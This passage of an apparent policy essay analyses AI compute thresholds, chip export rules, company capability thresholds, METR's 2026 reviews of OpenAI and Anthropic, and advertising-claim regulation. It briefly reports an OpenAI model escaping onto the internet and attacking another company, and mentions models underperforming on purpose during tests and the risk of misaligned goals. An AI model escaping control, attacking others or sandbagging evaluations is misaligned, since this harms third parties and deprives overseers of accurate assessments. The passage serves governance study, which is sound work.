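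The amendments also removed a requirement that a frontier model's training compute cost more than $100 million, which was probably an improvement. At 40% utilisation, $10^{26}$ operations take about 69 million chip-hours on chips like those in the example. That would cost $139 million at $2 an hour but $69 million at $1, so falling prices would have exempted models that the act was meant to cover.

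None of the thresholds counts the computing done when people use a model, though more of it can raise the model's scores considerably. *Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that an ability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only $10^{24}$ in a model that reasons at length or makes many attempts. The hundredfold saving is illustrative rather than measured, but it would put the second model below all three thresholds.

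### How far a fixed threshold drifts in three years

Bengio and colleagues report studies suggesting that the training compute language models need to reach a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year, though the evidence is consistent with any factor from two to six. The table shows how much compute a developer would need in three years to match models trained at today's thresholds.

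| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over three years | To match a model that took $10^{25}$ FLOP | To match a model that took $10^{26}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 8-fold | $1.3 \times 10^{24}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{25}$ |
| 3-fold | 27-fold | $3.7 \times 10^{23}$ | $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 6-fold | 216-fold | $4.6 \times 10^{22}$ | $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ |

If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a model as capable as one at California's threshold today would fall below the EU's lower threshold in three years. If it fell sixfold each year, a model as capable as one at the EU's threshold today would need, in three years, less than the $10^{23}$ FLOP at which the Commission expects a model to be general-purpose. The correction for 40% utilisation is only a factor of 2.5.

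Bengio and colleagues write that at the upper end of this range, models could match existing abilities with 10 to 100 times less compute by 2030. That estimate seems too low, since sixfold gains a year would compound to more than 100-fold within three years.

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year, a rate that would compound to about 2,200-fold over three years. This is the cost of running models, not training them, so it doesn't belong in the table. But it suggests that an ability only wealthy users can afford today may soon be cheap, and the thresholds don't take that into account.

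A fixed threshold also becomes too broad over time. The compute used to train leading models has been growing about fivefold a year, according to Bengio and colleagues, or 125-fold over three years. More and more models will therefore exceed $10^{25}$ FLOP while being far less capable than the leaders. These models shouldn't count as high-impact under the EU's definition, which is relative to the most advanced models of the day.

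Whether the threshold becomes too low or too high therefore depends on its purpose. A single threshold cannot serve for long both to supervise only the leading developers and to guard against a particular danger, such as help with building a weapon. A regulator would have to raise it regularly for the first purpose but lower it for the second, because the dangerous ability will need less and less compute.

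### Chip export limits

The United States also uses computing figures to restrict exports of AI chips, as *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (2026) notes. These rules rely on a chip's rated performance, since the seller can't know what utilisation the buyer will achieve.

The US Commerce Department's main measure for chip export controls since October 2023 has been *total processing performance*. This is a chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, is rated at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores about 15,800. The October 2023 rule required a licence to export to China any chip that scored 4,800 or more.

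The export score treats numerical precision differently from the EU's training threshold. Many chips work twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, but their export score is the same for both. The Commission counts every operation equally, so on these chips a training run of the same length and utilisation would count as twice as much compute with 8-bit numbers.

Rated speed can be a poor guide to how well a chip runs a finished model. To write each token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory, and its *memory bandwidth* is how fast it can do so. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market with a score of about 2,400, only 15% of the H100's, but the H20 can read 4,000 gigabytes per second and the H100 3,350. If a model's parameters take up 70 gigabytes and the chip serves one user at a time, the H20 can write at most 57 tokens per second and the H100 at most 48.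 The H100 is far better for training and for serving many users at once, because those tasks require much more arithmetic each time the chip reads the parameters.

Software also affects utilisation. If a rival chip has the same rated speed as Nvidia's but its less mature software achieves 20% utilisation instead of 40%, the buyer needs twice as many chips to do the same work. An export limit based on rated speed applies equally to both chips.

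The US government has since taken account of memory. In April 2025 it began requiring licences for exports to China of the H20 and of chips that matched its memory bandwidth or the speed of its connections to other chips. A January 2026 rule allows officials to consider licences for China case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 and has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Using two figures makes it harder to design a chip that stays under the limits but performs well in use, though neither figure reflects the quality of the software.

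### Compute as a first filter

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing rapidly, and concluded that the thresholds, as written, would probably fail to reduce risk. *Beyond Training* describes a similar criticism, that more training compute doesn't always mean more risk and that some abilities depend on how people use a model.

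Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but argue that it is the best measure available for deciding which models regulators should examine more closely. It correlates with ability, developers can measure it early, and outsiders can in principle verify it. They argue that regulators should use compute as an initial filter and shouldn't use it to determine which safeguards a model needs.

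Hooker's criticism is weaker against a compute threshold used as a filter than against one used as a measure of danger, provided that regulators can correct the filter's mistakes. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is much worse than catching a harmless one above it, because the dangerous model may escape scrutiny altogether, while the harmless one only creates some paperwork for its developer. The EU can correct both mistakes, since developers can rebut the presumption and the Commission can designate smaller models, but California and New York would have to change their laws to do so. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks, and that it might then need to pass another law.

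Regular updates to the threshold would help with drift. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU that Heim also worked on, proposes reviewing the threshold at set intervals. It also suggests ways to check developers' figures, such as comparing two separate methods of estimating compute, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. An automatic yearly adjustment would be risky, because plausible efficiency gains over three years range from 8-fold to 216-fold.

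Tests of ability could show how far the threshold has drifted, and the AI Act already allows the Commission to add benchmarks to its criteria. One proposal for the EU would combine several test scores into one measure and compare each model with a reference model. The suggested tests include HumanEval, the hardest problems in MATH, and GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions on which, according to Bengio and colleagues, leading models already outperform experts with PhDs. Tests this easy can't separate today's strongest models, so the Commission would have to keep replacing them and retest the reference model each time.

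California may find it harder to move away from compute. When the state's Department of Technology reviews the definition of a frontier model, SB 53 requires it to consider whether developers can apply the definition before training, how simple it is and whether outsiders can verify it. A definition based on test scores is hard to apply before training because there is no model to test yet. The state could keep compute as the trigger for notifying regulators and use later tests to decide which further duties apply. For that to work, the compute threshold would have to be low enough to include small, efficient models, so more developers would have to file notifications.

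## Capability thresholds and rules on advertised claims

Training compute can help a regulator choose which models to examine, but deciding what safeguards a finished model needs requires testing what it can do. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a law or company policy requires added safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI use such thresholds, and the EU, through its code for AI developers, asks companies to define them.

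### From a named danger to a safeguard

To set a threshold, a company names a danger, describes the ability that would make it serious, chooses tests and a pass mark for that ability, and commits to safeguards for any model that reaches the mark. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches High before releasing it. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

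OpenAI classes a model as Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many "hardened real-world critical systems" and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI can't test these abilities on real hospitals and power stations, so it has to infer them from exercises. The wording also leaves a lot of room for judgment. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped onto the internet and attacked another company, and Fortune (2026) reported a dispute over whether the model had met the Critical threshold. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network thought that if it hadn't, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another view was that the model might have to find a more severe kind of flaw to qualify, such as one that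 gives an attacker control of a computer's operating system.

The next month, OpenAI acted without settling whether a model had reached the threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

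Anthropic's policy, whose current version dates from July (Anthropic, 2026), has a threshold for automated AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways to reach it. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" its models to improve as much in one year as they would in two at the earlier pace. The second also requires that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up and that the trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

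Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that its threshold meant a doubling in the rate at which AI improves, not in researchers' productivity. In a simple model by Cotra, discoveries depend equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, and doubling the labour makes discoveries come only about 1.4 times as fast. Cotra estimates that they would have to come two to three times as fast for overall progress to double, which would take four to nine times as much labour. A threshold based on productivity would therefore have applied much sooner.

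OpenAI set its Critical level for self-improvement higher, so an acceleration that meets Anthropic's threshold can fall well short of OpenAI's. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, one way to reach the Critical level was to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

### What the EU's Code asks of testers

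A threshold gives little protection if the tester gets a poor result from a capable model. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low, but the ARC-AGI-3 experiments show that such choices can change a score by tens of points.

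Developers who sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) commit to using elicitation that is at least state of the art when they test for systemic risk. This can include better prompts and harnesses, more computing power per answer, added tools and further training. Where misuse is part of the risk, testers must match what a realistic attacker could get out of the model. They must also test the model with software and tools like those customers are likely to use, and guard against a model that underperforms on purpose. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the AI Act.

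The Code also requires a safety margin when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for weak elicitation, the accuracy of similar past assessments, and improvements in the model's abilities after the test. The Code doesn't specify the size of the margin, and the developer makes the first judgment about which attackers are realistic. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with the Code and with California's law. The framework has risk tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation, and for loss of control.

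### Why an assessor should use a higher estimate than a forecaster

One way to choose a safety margin is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that a model has passed a threshold. Suppose that missing a dangerous model costs nine times as much as restricting a harmless one. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of $9p$, and acting has an expected cost of $1-p$. Acting is cheaper when $9p > 1-p$, which means when $p$ is more than 10%. This is the same as acting whenever the 90th percentile of the estimate is above the threshold. More generally, the right percentile is

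$$\frac{\text{cost of a miss}}{\text{cost of a miss} + \text{cost of a false alarm}}$$

For a forecaster, guessing too high is usually about as bad as guessing too low. When the two errors are equally bad, the formula gives the 50th percentile, or median, of the estimate.

METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much this can matter. The central estimate was 11.3 hours and the upper end of the 95% interval was 40 hours. If the uncertainty above the centre is log-normal, meaning that it follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the upper end lies 1.96 standard deviations above the centre and the 90th percentile lies 1.28 above it. The 90th percentile is therefore

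$$11.3 \times \left(\frac{40}{11.3}\right)^{1.28/1.96} \approx 26 \text{ hours}$$

| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Percentile to act on | Horizon to assume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50th | 11 hours |
| 3 | 75th | 17 hours |
| 9 | 90th | 26 hours |
| 19 | 95th | 33 hours |
| 99 | 99th | 51 hours |

If a safety rule applied to models with a horizon of at least 20 hours, a forecaster would be right to report that Sol was probably below the threshold. An assessor would still be right to apply the rule if wrongly exempting a model were nine times as bad as wrongly including one. A buyer might need to adjust in the other direction. If relying on an agent that can't do the job costs nine times as much as doing without one that can, the buyer should use the 10th percentile of the horizon estimate, which is about 6.6 hours given METR's lower bound of 5 hours.

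The illustration uses a time horizon in hours, but neither company defines its AI research threshold that way, and skill at software tasks is only indirect evidence of a dangerous ability. The horizon is for a 50% success rate, and an attacker who can try many times may need a much lower one. METR's interval mainly reflects uncertainty from the choice of tasks, so it doesn't allow for an attacker with a better harness.

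The treatment of cheating affects the result even more than the choice of percentile does. The same calculation without the cheating runs gives a 90th percentile of about 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. METR's suite has no tasks nearly that long, so the figure shows little except that the data can't rule out very high ability.

Safeguards also take time to build. If the horizon doubles every four months and a safeguard takes four months to prepare, work on it has to begin when the estimate reaches half the threshold. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy tried to provide such a buffer, based on a sixfold increase in scale between tests. But Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it couldn't confidently predict, using its methods, what a model would be able to do after such an increase.

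### The cost of acting too early

The nine-to-one ratio is an assumption, and critics of precaution would dispute it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a rule of avoiding risk can't guide decisions, because restrictions also create risks. For example, withholding a model that finds software flaws keeps it from the people who would fix those flaws. OpenAI similarly argues in its August announcement that such models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do.

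In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it, and that keeping powerful models in a few hands could make society more fragile. They would rather strengthen defences that work no matter who has the models.

Sunstein's objection is a reason to count the losses from restriction properly, and the formula allows this. If those losses are three times as large as assumed, the ratio falls from nine to three and the assessor should use 17 hours instead of 26. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is harder to answer, because someone who can freely choose both numbers in the ratio can justify almost any decision.

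Choosing a separate trigger for each safeguard helps. Suppose a missed danger does 90 units of harm and either of two measures would prevent it. If needless monitoring does 1 unit of harm, a company should start monitoring once the chance of danger passes about 1%. If needlessly withholding the model does 30, it should withhold the model only once the chance passes 25%. OpenAI roughly followed this logic with GPT-6 Astra, tightening security and monitoring while it was still unsure. It released the model in September, so those precautions don't seem to have caused a long delay.

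### How reviewers judged the thresholds in 2026

After testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June, METR concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. OpenAI had given METR a "railfree" version of the model, access to its raw reasoning and a guide to setting up OpenAI's own coding harness, all of which help testers draw out what a model can do. But METR didn't trust its time-horizon estimates, so it based the conclusion on indirect evidence. The conclusion was probably right, because full automation is a very demanding standard. The same evidence would be much less convincing for a model close to the threshold.

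This was still an improvement on OpenAI's previous practice. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no outside evaluators in the safety document for GPT-5.5, and the framework never makes clear what would count as a "superhuman research-scientist". METR acknowledged that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information, and warned readers not to treat its test as robust formal oversight.

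Anthropic's evidence about its models drew stronger criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument, based partly on a staff survey, that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and the known difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because its own tests and the lack of public reports of such automation supported it.

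An October review covered a different danger, that a model might pursue harmful goals of its own. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing. If the risk is low mainly because models have limited ability, each new model weakens the case that the risk is low, and missing a capability threshold becomes more serious.

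METR had much better access for its November study of whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent over eleven weeks on the study, interviewed staff about fifteen times and took no payment. METR found a 1.9-fold speed-up, but other reasonable methods of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

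Assuming a log-normal distribution, the main estimate and its interval of 1.5 to 2.8 imply about a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. An assessor should then act if a miss would be more than about one and a half times as bad as a false alarm, which is a much weaker condition than the nine-to-one assumption. This calculation covers only statistical uncertainty, and Anthropic's threshold also depends on how much of the speed-up comes from AI and which earlier period is the baseline.

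The estimate also depends on models the public hasn't seen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that the released models alone could fit a pattern of steady progress with one jump. AP (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the important qualification that METR's estimate was for clearly specified tasks.

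The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, had described the same acceleration more cautiously, as a speed-up of less than a factor of 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and Anthropic thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators. "Less than 2" was accurate, but it gave readers little sign that the company was within 2% of its own threshold on that measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

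On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, the company had said in its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think this model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because the safety document was about a single model, while the filing was about where the company's research is heading.

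Acting on expectations makes sense for a danger of this kind. A benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it has happened, and Anthropic acknowledged in its filing of 2 November that it had noticed an earlier acceleration only afterwards. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because the filing doesn't identify the future models or give the size or timing of the expected speed-up. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic says it redacted key evidence to withhold information that could help other developers.

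Meeting the threshold doesn't commit Anthropic to a pause. The company's plans include recording critical AI development work, using AI to look for threats from staff and from AI systems, and testing more systematically for harmful goals. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

### When a company claims too much

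Advertising rules deal with the opposite problem, when customers get less than the advertised performance. In the United States, a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against misleading claims.

In April 2025 the FTC brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but independent testing found it was only 53% accurate on general text. Guessing would be about 50% accurate if half the texts were AI-written. According to the FTC, Workado had claimed that the tool was trained on a wide range of material, including blog posts, when it was built to work only on academic writing.

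The final order, from August 2025, bars Workado from making claims about how well such products work unless it has reliable evidence. The company also had to notify customers and must report to the FTC on its compliance. The order imposed no fine, so it may do little to deter other companies from making claims before they have evidence.

A 2024 settlement in Texas did more to make a company describe usable capability. Pieces Technologies, which sells hospitals AI software that summarises patients' records, had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The state's attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate, which the company denied. Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a measure, it must explain what the measure means and how it calculated it.

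Claims about context window size are a harder case, because OpenAI's million-token claim for GPT-5.4 was literally true and OpenAI published the weak retrieval scores alongside it. The FTC can treat a literally true claim as deceptive if reasonable customers would draw a false conclusion from it. But it would have to show that customers took "supports a million tokens" to mean "works well with a million tokens", and professional software developers might not read it that way.

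### Fuel-economy labels

US regulators have long corrected headline numbers for the public. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) measures cars' fuel economy in a laboratory, and drivers once found that they couldn't match the published figures on the road. Starting with the 1985 model year, the EPA cut the laboratory results by 10% for city driving and 22% for highway driving before they went on the label. A car that got 20 miles per gallon in the city test was labeled at 18.

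The EPA took the same percentages off every car's test results, although cars differed in how much they lost on the road. For the 2008 model year, it changed the method to take account of tests with fast driving, hard acceleration, air conditioning and cold weather. Manufacturers could at first use a formula based on these tests instead of running all of them on every model. The formula lowered the city rating of a car that managed 20 miles per gallon in the city test from 18 to 16. The rating of the 2007 Toyota Prius, a hybrid that managed about 67 in the same test, fell from 60 to 48. The total reduction from the test result was 20% for the ordinary car and 28% for the Prius, so ratings under the old flat discount had overstated mileage more for the car with the higher test result.

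Even a good formula gives a wrong rating if the laboratory result is wrong. In 2012 Hyundai and Kia lowered the ratings of about 900,000 cars after the EPA found problems with their figures, and in 2014 they agreed to a $100 million penalty. The government alleged that they had chosen favourable results instead of averaging many tests. Developers could similarly choose favourable results on Chatbot Arena.

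The EPA was able to use the same flat percentages to adjust fuel-economy results for more than twenty years because the gap between laboratory and road results changed slowly. The gap between advertised and usable AI capabilities can close within months, as it did for OpenAI's context windows on the MRCR retrieval test. A regulator who wanted a similar label for AI would have to require a new test for each model, because a fixed percentage could soon be badly wrong.
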